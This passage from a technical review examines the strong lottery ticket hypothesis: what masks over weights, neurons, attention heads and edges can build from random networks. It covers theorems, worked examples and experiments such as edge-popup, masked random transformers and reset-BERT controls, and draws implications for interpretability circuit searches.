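The proofs so far cover plain layered networks, and attention adds a difficulty. A head compares tokens by multiplying a query vector with a key vector, each produced by a single weight matrix. Masking one random matrix can't turn it into an arbitrary one, because each entry either keeps its random value or becomes 0. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, observe that the score between two tokens depends only on the product of the query and key matrices, so the mask only has to get this product right.

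Each entry of the product is a sum over the key dimension, the length of the query and key vectors. In the random head, each term of that sum is one random query weight times one random key weight. The mask can keep or delete each term, so choosing which terms to keep is again a subset-sum problem. The value and output matrices also act only as a product, so the same argument covers what the head copies. The random network needs no extra layers this time, because each product already consists of two matrices.

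Otsuka and colleagues prove that a random attention layer with H heads contains, with high probability, a close copy of a given attention layer with H heads and d input dimensions if the random layer's key and value dimensions are on the order of d·log(H·d^(3/2)). This formula omits a term proportional to d·log(1/ε), where ε is the error tolerance. The error doesn't grow with the length of the text. They extend the result to whole transformers, but without the normalisation layers that real language models use, and their formula for the necessary width contains terms that grow with the square of the number of blocks.

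To test the theorem, they built small attention heads that estimate how fast a point moves around a circle, then copied each one by solving subset sums in 100 random heads. The average error closely followed 0.8·exp(−0.06·n), where n is the key and value dimension, so it halved with about every 12 extra dimensions. The error stayed bounded as the input sequence grew longer. In stacked transformer blocks, it was larger but fell at the same rate.

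Real heads are much narrower than the theorem requires. Each head in GPT-2 Small has a key and value dimension of 64, while the theorem requires a multiple of the residual stream's 768. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a mask could turn one of GPT-2's heads into any other, even if the weights were random. At most, it suggests that a mask could do this for heads that read only a few of the 768 dimensions.

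Otsuka and colleagues also used gradient descent to learn masks for randomly initialised models of the GPT-2 family. Their proof uses query and key weights that are larger than usual by a factor of the fourth root of the key dimension, which is about 2.8 for these models. When they scaled up the random weights by this factor, the masked models predicted text better, and their loss approached that of trained models. Larger and smaller factors gave a worse loss. The theorem doesn't cover these models, so the results are evidence that masks can build useful networks even when its conditions don't hold. A later section covers wider tests on random networks.

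### A mask that exists may be hard to find

All these theorems prove that a good mask exists, but a search may still miss it. Malach and colleagues show that no efficient method can be sure to find the best mask for every dataset. They prove that a wide enough random three-layer network contains a close copy of every two-layer target of a given width, so a fast method for finding the best mask would also find a two-layer network about as good as the best one. Earlier work had shown that finding such a network is computationally hard for arbitrary data, under standard assumptions, so finding the best mask is hard too.

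This should give little reassurance to someone worried about built circuits. Malach and colleagues point out that training a network's weights is just as hard in the worst case, yet gradient descent often works well. The worst case concerns data that someone could construct to defeat any fast method, so we can infer little from it about the tasks researchers usually study.

Finding the mask is hard mainly because the target is unknown. Once the target weights are known, the task splits into many small subset-sum problems. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale solved enough of these for a network with 25 million 8-bit weights in about 33 minutes on one processor, without running any in parallel. But they note that the target is only a device of the proof, and that identifying it is hard. A circuit search is guided only by a score on the task, and its masks may use far less than their full capacity.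 When Pensia and colleagues learned masks from a score, networks with about the same number of weights reached different accuracies depending on how the weights were arranged.

The proofs also don't cover trained base networks. They allow any weight distribution with a uniform part, including the normal distribution, but they require the weights to be independent, which trained weights are not. Training could make it harder to build a network by masking if it leaves many weights close to zero or nearly identical, because their subset sums would cover fewer targets. It could also make it easier, since a mask could start from features the network has already learned instead of assembling everything from random numbers.

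## Proofs and examples of what masks over neurons, heads and edges can build

Neuron masks can't use the constructions of the previous section, because they can't cut single weights. They can still build functions that a random network never computed, but the proofs usually need much wider networks, and a recent theorem shows that some of the extra width is unavoidable. These theorems don't cover heads or edges, for which small worked examples are more informative.

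### Dropping neurons instead of training the output layer

Take a random network with one hidden layer and the output

g(x) = Σ uᵢ·σ(wᵢ·x),

where wᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i, uᵢ is its outgoing weight and σ is the ReLU. A neuron mask keeps or drops each term of the sum. Malach and colleagues compare this with an older method called random features, which leaves every wᵢ random and trains every uᵢ.

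Random features can do anything a neuron mask can, since dropping a neuron is the same as setting its uᵢ to zero. Malach and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 proves the converse. Suppose n random neurons, with trained outgoing weights no larger than C, reach an average squared error of at most ε. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, a random network whose width is polynomial in n, C, 1/ε and 1/δ has a neuron mask that reaches the same error, provided the output can be multiplied by a single constant.

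The proof divides the wide network into many blocks of n neurons. Training would give each neuron in a block some best outgoing weight, say 0.4, and the mask keeps the neuron only if its random outgoing weight is close to 0.4. Few neurons survive, so a single block is useless on its own. But every neuron survives with the same probability, so the effect of the missing neurons averages out over many blocks. The sum of the masked blocks is then proportional to the average of the trained blocks, and the constant restores its size.

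Malach and colleagues also show that neuron masks can memorise. For m examples with arbitrary labels, the necessary width is polynomial in m and 1/λ, where λ is close to zero if the random neurons barely distinguish some of the examples. If the labels are yes or no, only the sign of the output matters and the constant is unnecessary. Kumar and colleagues' memorising network, described earlier, needed exponentially many neurons because it kept one almost perfectly matching neuron per example, whereas this mask combines many weak matches. The mask is also easy to find by fitting the outgoing weights of each block and keeping the neurons whose random weights are close to the fitted ones. The theorem doesn't specify the polynomial, so we can't tell from it whether a layer with 3,072 neurons, as in GPT-2 Small, would be wide enough.

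### Copies of neurons, and learned biases

Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result that needs no output constant in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*. Their neurons also have random biases, constants added to the weighted sums. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any error tolerance, a wide enough random layer has, with high probability, a neuron mask that keeps the network's output within that tolerance of the function throughout the region.

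Their proof starts from an ordinary network that approximates the function, and widens the random layer until it contains a near-copy of each of that network's neurons. The layer may need to be enormous. If the random numbers are uniform between −1 and 1, each has a one-in-ten chance of landing within 0.1 of a given value between −0.9 and 0.9. A neuron with two inputs, a bias and one outgoing weight has four numbers to match, so the chance that all of them do is one in 10,000. With 768 inputs, the chance is one in 10⁷⁷⁰. Williams and colleagues accordingly present the theorem as a statement about existence, not about realistic widths.

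They are mainly interested in networks where gradient descent trains only the biases. A very negative bias keeps a ReLU neuron at zero for every input in the region, so trained biases can do whatever a neuron mask can. In one experiment, a single random layer of 32,000 neurons learned seven image-classification tasks, with a separate set of biases for each. On most tasks it performed about as well as a network of the same size with all of its roughly 25 million weights and biases trained.

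When one of the fitted ablation constants discussed earlier replaces a removed head's output, it shifts the inputs of later neurons, just as changing their biases would. One constant has only 768 numbers, so it can't set the biases of 3,072 neurons independently. But the theorem shows that learned biases alone can build new functions in a wide enough network, so fitted constants may do more than prevent damage.

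### Bends that have to cancel

Neuron masks are subject to the limits of random features. Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2019 that random features can't approximate certain single ReLU neurons on normally distributed inputs unless the number of features or the size of the outgoing weights grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d. Kamath and colleagues showed in 2020 that large outgoing weights don't help. But Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* that both proofs allow the target neuron a bias on the order of d⁴, which is about 350 billion when d is 768. So the difficulty might come from the bias rather than the restriction to whole neurons.

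Ferré and colleagues remove the biases and ask how many random neurons a mask needs to choose from to approximate one neuron σ(w*·x), where w* has length √d. The incoming weights of the N hidden neurons follow a standard normal distribution, and all outgoing weights are 1. Their Theorem 1 states that if

N < min(c₀·d/ε, 2^(c₁·d))

for certain constants c₀ and c₁, then with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as d grows, every neuron mask misses the target by at least a constant times ε somewhere in a ball of fixed radius greater than 2.

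To see why, set one input to t, another to 1 and the rest to 0. A neuron with weights a and b on these two inputs outputs σ(a·t + b). Its graph against t is flat on one side of t = −b/a and sloped on the other, so it bends there. A target whose weights are all 1 bends once, at t = −1. The random neurons bend elsewhere, for example at −2 with weights of 0.5 and 1, or at 0.5 with weights of 2 and −1. The masked network must bend near −1 and be almost straight everywhere else, so any other sizeable bend needs an opposite bend close by to cancel it.

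We can divide the range of t into on the order of 1/ε pieces of length ε. If a mask keeps many neurons, each piece has a fair chance of containing a bend that nothing cancels, and the chance that every unwanted bend cancels is exponentially small in 1/ε. The inputs also form d/2 pairs, and the bends for different pairs are independent. A given mask with many neurons therefore works with probability at most about e^(−c·d/ε), for some constant c. Since there are only 2ᴺ masks, N must be at least on the order of d/ε before any of them is likely to work.

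Masks that keep few neurons have fewer bends to cancel, but the probability that a mask with k neurons succeeds is still at most about e^(−c·k·d). There can be enough such masks to offset this low probability only if N is exponential in d, which is why the theorem has the term 2^(c₁·d).

When all outgoing weights are 1, bends can't cancel, because every ReLU bends upwards. The proof allows for cancellation anyway, and Ferré and colleagues extend it to outgoing weights that are randomly 1 or −1. Their Theorem 2 covers normally distributed outgoing weights and gives a lower bound on N of order √d·log(d)/ε. Its proof relies on the simpler observation that, along each of d − 1 lines, at least one neuron must bend within ε/√d of the target's bend. A random neuron does so with probability of order ε/√d, and the logarithm appears because every line needs such a neuron.

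Neither theorem shows that d/ε neurons are enough. Ferré and colleagues conjecture that the number needed grows exponentially with d, as it does for random features with large biases. They prove this only for masks that keep a single neuron. That neuron must point in almost the same direction as the target, even if its output can be rescaled by a constant.

The proven bound is too weak to settle the question for GPT-2 Small. For a target of length 1, Theorem 1 gives a bound of √d/ε neurons, up to an unknown constant. With d = 768 inputs and an error of ε = 0.01, this is about 2,770 neurons if the constant is 1, slightly fewer than an MLP layer has.

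### Is a weight mask really better at this?

Ferré and colleagues describe an exponential gap between their bound and that of Pensia and colleagues, who need only on the order of d·log(d/ε) hidden neurons when the mask can delete single weights. However, the two results concern slightly different networks. In the weight-mask proof, another ReLU follows the sum and produces the target's bend, whereas in Ferré and colleagues' network the sum is the final output.

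Without that extra ReLU, a weight mask would also need on the order of 1/ε neurons. On the line described above, a neuron's output bends near −1 only if its two weights are nearly equal. Deleting the weight on the fixed input moves the bend to 0, and deleting the weight on t removes the bend, so the mask can't create a bend near −1 unless the weights are already nearly equal.

For a fair comparison, both kinds of mask need the final ReLU. The argument for Theorem 2 then fails, because no hidden neuron has to produce the bend. The argument for Theorem 1 probably still works for outgoing weights of 1 and −1, since the bends of the kept neurons must cancel wherever the target is positive. Ferré and colleagues do not prove this version, so the exponential gap is plausible but not quite established.

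### One subset for several numbers

Neuron masks have a second limitation, even when bends cause no trouble. A neuron usually sends its output to several later neurons, and a neuron mask must keep or drop all these connections together. Suppose five hidden neurons feed two later ones. The first row below repeats the random numbers from the subset-sum example in the previous section.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Target |
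|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the first later neuron | 0.83 | −0.41 | 0.27 | −0.12 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| To the second later neuron | −0.35 | 0.62 | 0.48 | −0.77 | 0.19 | 0.32 |

A weight mask can choose a different subset of weights in each row. It can keep columns 1, 2 and 4 in the first row, which add up to 0.30, and columns 1, 3 and 5 in the second, which add up to 0.32. A neuron mask has to keep or drop entire columns, so if it keeps 1, 2 and 4, the second sum is −0.50. The best of its 32 choices keeps columns 1 and 2, which gives sums of 0.42 and 0.27 and misses the first target by 0.12.

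By a counting argument, r rows need at least about r·log₂(1/ε) columns. da Cunha, d'Amore and Natale (2023), in *Polynomially Overparameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets*, prove that on the order of r⁶·log²(r/ε) columns are enough for some subset to match a target of moderate size with a fixed positive probability. A later revision of the paper lowers this to r⁴·log(r/ε), and they conjecture that the right number is nearly proportional to r. Applying the one-row theorem directly would require exponentially many columns. Their proof also allows for dependence among the numbers in a column, which arises because each is the product of a separate outgoing weight and the neuron's one remaining incoming weight.

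da Cunha and colleagues use this result for convolutional networks, which process images with small filters that slide across the picture. Removing a filter is like removing a neuron. They show that a random convolutional network with twice as many layers as the target contains a close copy of it if the network is wide enough. In every other layer, the mask first cuts each filter down to a single input channel, in a pattern that is the same for every target. It then removes whole filters, and only this second choice depends on the target.

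In the revised paper, the theorem asks for a number of filters per input channel on the order of

s⁵·c⁵·log²(s·c·c₀·ℓ/ε),

where s is the number of positions a filter covers, c₀ and c are the numbers of input and output channels, and ℓ is the number of layers in the target. This is polynomial but huge. For 3 × 3 filters and 64 output channels, s⁵·c⁵ is already about 63 trillion.

For a layer with d inputs and a single output, the same formula gives only about d·log²(d/ε) hidden neurons. This is far fewer than d/ε because, with the fixed cuts, each hidden neuron reads one input and can bend only where that input is zero. The bends that have to cancel are therefore all in the same place.

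### Fewer bits, and clumsier ones

These results suggest that grouping weights into neurons limits what a mask can build by more than the loss of bits alone would, although no single theorem here is stated that way. For a target neuron with 100 inputs, specifying the weights to within 0.001 takes about 100·log₂(1,000), or 1,000 bits. A neuron mask has one bit per hidden neuron, and by Theorem 1 it needs at least on the order of d/ε bits, which is 100,000 if the constant is 1. Most of those bits are useless because each one adds or removes an entire function with a bend in an arbitrary place. Far fewer bits would be enough after da Cunha and colleagues' fixed cuts.

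This inference is about random neurons. Training can leave neurons whose bends already coincide, as in the five-neuron network at the start, where neurons 2 and 3 have identical incoming weights, so a neuron mask may be able to build more from a trained layer than from a random one of the same width.

A circuit search also doesn't need a small error on every input in a region, only a good score on a dataset. Ye, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist*, analyse a search of this kind for a network that averages the outputs of its hidden neurons. The search starts with no neurons and keeps adding the one that lowers the loss most. After n steps, the loss exceeds that of the best weighted average of all the neurons by at most a constant times 1/n. If weighted averages can fit the labels exactly, even after any small change to the labels, the loss falls as 1/n².

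The faster rate also holds for layers with random weights, but its assumptions exclude the ReLU. Because the loss is a squared error, the typical error falls as 1/n, so halving it takes about twice as many steps. By contrast, a subset-sum construction would need only a fixed number of extra candidates to halve the error.

Ye and colleagues show that a simple procedure can assemble a good fit from random neurons when there are roughly more independent neurons than examples. With 200 examples, an MLP layer of GPT-2 Small has enough neurons to meet that rough condition, although the model is trained and has more than one hidden layer. The result also isn't strictly about binary masks, because the search can pick the same neuron several times, which gives it more weight, and averaging rescales the output each time a neuron is added.

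### Heads in one layer and in two

Otsuka and colleagues prove their theorem about attention for masks that delete single weights inside heads, so it doesn't establish what deleting whole heads can do. The argument from near-copies also applies to heads, because a head's output changes only slightly if its weights change slightly. In principle, a layer with enough random heads contains near-copies of any given set of heads. But a head in GPT-2 Small has 196,608 weights, and by the same estimate as for neurons, a random head would match a given head once in 10¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ tries.

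Within one attention layer, a head mask is easy to describe. Removing one head leaves the outputs of the others unchanged, so the masked layer outputs

Σ bⱼ·hⱼ(x),

where hⱼ(x) is the contribution of head j and bⱼ is its mask bit. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer, so a mask on one layer can choose among 4,096 sums of fixed terms. This is the same situation as with neurons in a single hidden layer, except that there are far fewer terms and each is a more complicated function.

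With two layers, removing a head can also change what a later head does. Suppose the input is two tokens, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, followed by a third token where the network gives its answer. Two heads in the first layer write to one coordinate of the residual stream at the third token. Head P writes +1 if x₁ is 1 and −1 if x₁ is 0. Head Q always writes −3. Head R, in the second layer, reads the sum of these two values. It attends to the first token if the sum is positive and to the second if it is negative, then copies that token's value to the output.

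| x₁, x₂ | Sum read by R, all heads kept | Output, all heads kept | Sum read by R, Q removed | Output, Q removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −4 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | −4 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | −2 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | −2 | 1 | +1 | 1 |

The full network always copies x₂. Changing one mask bit to remove Q makes the network output 1 if at least one of the two tokens is 1, which is the logical function OR. No head in the full network computes OR, since P carries x₁, R carries x₂ and Q carries neither. No weighted sum of their outputs gives OR either, even with a constant added, because changing x₁ from 0 to 1 would have to raise the sum when x₂ is 0 but not when x₂ is 1.

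The example depends on setting ablated outputs to zero. Q always writes −3, so replacing its output with its average would change nothing. Mean ablation therefore stops a mask from removing a constant that a later head relies on, but it doesn't prevent construction in general.

### Choosing what each component reads

An edge mask can build functions that no head mask can, because it can hide Q's output from one later component without hiding it from the others. For example, the second layer could have a second head, S, that reads the same coordinate as R and attends in the same way but writes the negative of the value it copies. In the full network, R and S always cancel, so the output is 0.

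If we cut only the edge from Q to R, R computes OR and S still contributes −x₂, so the output is 1 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and 0 otherwise. None of the 16 masks over the four heads can produce this function. If both R and S remain, they receive the same sum and their outputs cancel. If only one remains, its output is, up to sign, a copy of x₂, the OR, or the result of spreading attention evenly over the tokens.

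An edge mask still has limited control over any one component. In GPT-2 Small, the input to the last MLP layer is a sum of 156 vectors, which come from the token encoding, 144 heads and 11 earlier MLP layers. An edge mask has one bit for each vector, which determines whether that vector is included in the sum. The sum has 768 coordinates, and setting them all to within 0.01 takes about 5,100 bits. The mask's 156 bits could set at most 23 coordinates to that precision. A weight mask has about 2.4 million bits in that layer's input matrix alone.

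The mask is also the same for every text. Each text has its own set of 156 vectors, and the same subset has to give the right sum every time, as in the example with two rows. If a component depends on only one direction of its input, as R does, 156 choices can set the input's value along that direction very precisely on a single text. Because the number of subsets is limited, they could do this to within 0.01 on at most 23 unrelated texts. The same mask can work on more texts only if the vectors vary from text to text in a way that already suits the task.

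A complete edge mask makes such choices for many components. With separate query, key and value inputs for each head, GPT-2 Small has 445 places that read from the stream, and a choice at an early one changes the vectors available to later ones. The overall limit is therefore the full edge mask's 32,491 bits, rather than a single reader's 156. How many of those bits an edge mask can use depends on whether the trained network contains arrangements like those of P, Q, R and S. These were easy to exploit in the example because it was built to contain them.

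## Experiments with masks on random networks

A random network has learned nothing, so when a mask makes it perform a task, the mechanism can't be one the network had already learned. But many studies also train an output layer, which can account for much of the performance by itself because even random neurons pass on information about the input. The clearest experiments therefore train only the mask.

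### Scoring weights instead of training them

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) introduced such masks, which they called supermasks, in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*. They had noticed that some lottery tickets beat chance before any training, so they searched for masks that would make a random network as accurate as possible. Each weight has some probability of being kept on each pass and is otherwise set to zero, and gradient descent adjusts these probabilities. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their masked random networks reached 65.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%.

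Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, suspected that the random draws were holding this search back. A large network would almost never draw the same subnetwork twice, which makes the gradient estimates unstable. Their own algorithm, edge-popup, makes no draws. (An "edge" here is a single weight, not a connection between components.) Every weight has a positive score, and each layer keeps the k% of its weights with the highest scores. After each batch of examples, the score s of the weight w from neuron u to neuron v changes by the rule

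s ← s − α · (∂L/∂Iᵥ) · w · Zᵤ,

where α is the learning rate, L the loss, Iᵥ the input to neuron v and Zᵤ the output of neuron u. The product w·Zᵤ is what the weight contributes to v's input, or would contribute if the mask kept it. The score rises when that contribution pushes the input in the direction that lowers the loss. Because removed weights get updates too, they can return.

Suppose a neuron has three incoming weights, the mask keeps only the one with the highest score, and the learning rate is 0.5. The gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's input, ∂L/∂Iᵥ, is 0.2, so a smaller input would lower the loss.

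| Weight | Output of earlier neuron | Contribution | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The second weight replaces the first, and the neuron's input falls from 0.4 to −0.3. Ramanujan and colleagues prove that every such swap lowers the loss on the current batch if the loss is smooth enough and the change in input is small.

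They froze everything except the scores, including the first and last layers and the normalisation parameters. Their main test was ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The base networks were ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, and each mask kept 30% of the weights. The random weights either followed a normal distribution or all had the same size within a layer, with random signs.

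| Base network | Weights kept | Masked, normal weights | Masked, equal-sized weights | Trained, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.6 million | 61.71% | 68.6% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 13 million | 66.15% | 72.3% | not given |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 20.6 million | 67.95% | 73.3% | 78.1% |

The best masked network scored 73.3%, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. None of the masked networks matched the score its own base network reached with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, which is easier, a masked six-layer network did match its trained version once it was wide enough.

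The equal-sized weights did better, even though the existence theorems apply only to weights that can take a continuous range of values. With equal sizes, the mask can only decide which connections exist, and every surviving weight in a layer is c or −c for a fixed c.

A mask that keeps 30% of the 69 million weights in the Wide ResNet-50 takes about 61 million bits to describe. The labels of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images hold at most 12.8 million bits, so by bit count the mask could store them all. Memorising those labels would not explain the accuracies, however, because they were measured on images outside the training set. A weight mask can therefore build a mechanism that generalises in a network that had no such mechanism before.

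Accuracy depends only partly on the number of surviving weights. When Ramanujan and colleagues widened a four-layer CIFAR-10 network but kept that number fixed, accuracy rose as the mask had more weights to choose from. Keeping between 30% and 70% of the weights worked best, and they note that the number of possible masks is largest at 50%. When the mask kept nearly all the weights, the outputs were essentially random.

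### Translation with one random layer

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, applied the same search to translation between German and English. Their transformer has six encoder layers, which read the source sentence, and six decoder layers, which write the translation. They reused a single random layer and gave each repetition its own mask. All masks kept half of the weights. The scores below are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

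| Network | German to English (IWSLT14) | English to German (WMT14) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 34.66 | 27.51 |
| Masked, everything random | 29.45 | 17.29 |
| Masked, trained embeddings | 30.95 | 20.35 |
| Masked, trained embeddings, twice as deep | 31.51 | 21.76 |
| Masked, trained embeddings, twice as wide | 34.14 | 25.24 |

Shen and colleagues emphasise the last row, where the masked network reaches 98% and 92% of the trained transformer's score. But that network's embeddings came from trained translation models, so it was not entirely random before masking. The second row is better evidence of what a mask can build, because the embeddings and output layer were random too. The masked network in that row reaches 85% of the trained score on the smaller dataset and 63% on the larger one.

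Repeating one random layer six times did about as well as drawing new random weights for each of the six layers. The repeated layers differ only in their masks, so all the specialisation between early and late layers must come from the masks.

Shen and colleagues also tested two language-understanding tasks with trained embeddings. On one of them, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the masked network reached 79% of the trained model's accuracy. This is less impressive than it looks, because always giving the more common of the two answers would be right at least half of the time.

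The closest later result for text prediction comes from Otsuka and colleagues, whose masked random GPT-2-family models approached the loss of trained ones. Nobody seems to have published a comparable result for a random transformer as large as current language models.

### Changing the weights during the search

Later methods improve on edge-popup by letting the random weights change. Chijiwa, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Pruning Randomly Initialized Neural Networks with Iterative Randomization*, redraw a random tenth of the removed weights at regular intervals, about once per pass through the data on CIFAR-10. They don't change the weights that the mask currently keeps.

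They also prove that redrawing weights can replace width. Their simplest construction, like Malach and colleagues', relies on finding single random paths of the right strength. Drawing each weight R times gives each hidden neuron R² possible pairs of values instead of one. For an error of 0.01 and a 99% chance of success, their bound falls from about 1.7 million hidden neurons without redrawing to 2 neurons with 1,000 draws per weight. For whole networks, a base network twice as wide as the target is enough if R is sufficiently large. The proof assumes that the right draws can be picked out afterwards, so it doesn't show that the search will find them.

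In *Randomly Initialized Subnetworks with Iterative Weight Recycling*, Gorbett and Whitley (2023) copy existing weight values instead of drawing new ones. At intervals, their method replaces the lowest-scoring fifth of a layer's weights with the values of the highest-scoring fifth. On ImageNet, using a random ResNet-50 with 70% of the weights removed, they report 67.13% accuracy for edge-popup, 69.11% with redrawing and 69.02% with recycling. With 80% removed, recycling still reached 68.87%. The gain over edge-popup may be smaller than these figures indicate, since Ramanujan and colleagues reached 68.6% with edge-popup on the same network with the same share of weights.

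These methods no longer test masks alone, because redrawing a weight until a useful value turns up is a slow way of training it. Chijiwa and colleagues note that storing the result takes one random seed and one mask for every round of draws. The limit of 2ⁿ functions for n mask bits therefore doesn't apply. Circuit searches don't change the base network's weights, so plain edge-popup is the better guide to what they could build.

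Gorbett and Whitley also found that almost identical runs on a random network produced very different masks of similar accuracy. We would expect this if many masks can build a solution and the network makes none of them more likely than the others.

### Neuron masks on a reset BERT

There is less evidence on coarser masks. Cao and colleagues tested their masks on BERT and on two reset versions of it. One had random weights in all its layers but kept the trained embeddings, and the other had random embeddings as well. They masked "neurons", which they define as single columns of 768 weights in any of BERT's matrices, including those in attention heads. They count 72 matrices with 768 columns each, so the mask has 55,296 bits.

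They compared the masks with the MLP probe and with fine-tuning, which trains all of BERT's weights. Part-of-speech tagging is scored by accuracy, parsing by the share of correctly labelled links between words, and finding names by F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Task and method | Trained BERT | Layers reset | Layers and embeddings reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, neuron mask | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
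| Tagging, MLP probe | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Tagging, fine-tuning | 95.69 | 86.47 | 84.42 |
| Parsing, neuron mask | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Parsing, MLP probe | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Parsing, fine-tuning | 89.93 | 79.10 | 74.48 |
| Names, neuron mask | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Names, MLP probe | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |
| Names, fine-tuning | 93.68 | 81.80 | 70.08 |

Most of the neuron mask's 87.53% on tagging probably comes from the trained embeddings and classifier, rather than from a tagger that the mask built out of random layers. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, and the embeddings place similar words close together. The residual stream carries the embeddings through the random layers to the classifier, which can predict the tag from them. Cao and colleagues likewise predict that a model with reset layers will do best on tasks that depend mainly on the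 word itself.

The table supports this. When the layers are random, the mask loses 32.6 points on parsing, which depends on how words relate to each other, compared with 5.9 on tagging. Resetting the embeddings too lowers the mask's scores by another 16.0 points on tagging, 14.5 on parsing and 37.3 on names. The classifier also contributes to the scores that remain, because a random embedding gives each word its own fixed vector, from which the classifier can learn the usual tags of common words.

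We would need results for the same classifier on a reset network with no mask to isolate the mask's contribution, and Cao and colleagues don't report them. The closest comparison is the MLP probe, which leaves the random layers unmasked. When only the layers are reset, the probe scores within 1.3 points of the mask on all three tasks. The mask may therefore have built very little, but the probe has over a million trained weights of its own and could have reached its score in a different way.

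The two models also differed in which layers the surviving weights were in. In the trained model, the masks for tagging kept weights mainly in earlier layers than the masks for parsing did, and the masks for names kept weights in later layers still. In the model with reset layers, the surviving weights were spread evenly across the layers.

### Node and edge searches on a shuffled network

Conmy and colleagues used reset networks to test circuit searches without a trained classifier. Their main test used a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. The task was induction, in which a pair of tokens appears in the text and the model must complete the pair when the first token appears again. For example, "ley" should follow "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs".

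They reset the network by permuting the trained query, key and value weights within each layer. This destroys the heads' functions but leaves the typical size of the activations almost unchanged. Each search then looked for a part of the shuffled network whose output matched that of the trained network. A successful search would have produced a circuit for a behaviour that the shuffled network doesn't have.

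The experiment used three search methods. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the paper's own method, works backwards from the output, tries cutting each edge in turn, and makes the cut permanent if it moves the output away from the target by less than a set threshold. The second method follows Cao and colleagues in learning a mask over nodes, such as heads, by gradient descent. The third ranks nodes by a gradient-based estimate of their importance and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

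All three methods came much closer to the target on the trained network than on the shuffled one, so all of them relied on something the network had learned. But both node methods also made progress on the shuffled network when they replaced removed outputs with zero, and the learned mask made some progress even when the replacement values came from altered inputs. Conmy and colleagues conclude that the node methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. They present these results only as plots, so it is hard to tell how large the effect is.

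This result seems to contradict the expectation that finer masks build more. The model has 305 edges but only 16 heads, and even with separate query, key and value parts for each head, a node mask has only a few dozen bits. However, the node search used gradient descent, which adjusts all the gates of a mask together, while the edge search used ACDC, which makes one irreversible cut at a time and may miss combinations that only work together. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether node masks can build more than edge masks.

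A node mask could also bring the output closer to the original model's without building induction. A shuffled head still writes to the residual stream, and removing one that writes nonsense may help even if the masked network never completes a pair. Zeros remove such a head's output, while values from an altered input would replace it with similar nonsense. This would explain why zeros helped more. Conmy and colleagues found that zeros gave better scores on both networks, and similarly suggest that zeros may disable components that work against the task.

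Their shuffled network keeps its trained embeddings and output weights, so it isn't quite blank either. A network with freshly drawn weights throughout would be a stricter control.

More recent controls on untrained networks mostly concern other methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that several kinds of analysis, including causal ones, can yield plausible explanations of random networks, and that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for readable features in individual dimensions of language models and repeats the search on random versions of three models with 4 to 7 billion weights. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the random models scored between 0.60 and 0.68 and the trained ones between 0.76 and 0.84. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between input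 embeddings that survive random layers, much as in the reset BERT. Neither paper reports how well a learned circuit mask does on an untrained language model of this size.

### A low score can be the search's fault

A high score on a random network proves that masks of that kind can build the behaviour, but a low score could mean either that no good mask exists or that the search failed to find one.

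Zhou and colleagues' original accuracy of 65.4% was well below what weight masks could achieve, so a low score can be misleading. Ramanujan and colleagues improved on it with the same algorithm, just by raising the learning rate and changing the distribution of the random weights. Edge-popup then did better still on the same architectures.

*Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) found a similar gap on a random network with six convolutional layers. A search modelled on Zhou's found no competitive masks once it had to remove more than half of the weights. Another search, which adjusts the mask without sampling or gradient estimators, reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 while keeping at most a quarter of the weights. Those sparse masks were available to both searches, so limited capacity does not explain why the first one failed.

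*Double-Scoring* (2026) tested masks that are not fitted closely to the frozen weights, including random masks and two kinds chosen by a quick gradient calculation before training. These masks did poorly with the weights frozen, but training the surviving weights brought accuracy to a level comparable to that of other sparse networks. Their connection patterns could therefore support the task, but only with different weight values. This suggests that edge-popup succeeds because it matches the mask closely to the network's random weights.

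These findings limit what we can infer from the reset BERT's parsing score of 54.31. The score could mean that neuron masks lack the capacity to build a parser from random layers, as the theorems about neurons would suggest. But the search also penalized every weight it kept, and a different search or a weaker penalty might have found a better mask. A shortage of training data doesn't explain the score, because fine-tuning the same reset model on the same data reached 79.10.

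With very coarse masks, researchers could test every one. The model that Conmy and colleagues shuffled has 16 heads, so there are only 65,536 possible head masks. Testing them all would show exactly how close the best one comes to induction, without relying on a search that might miss it.

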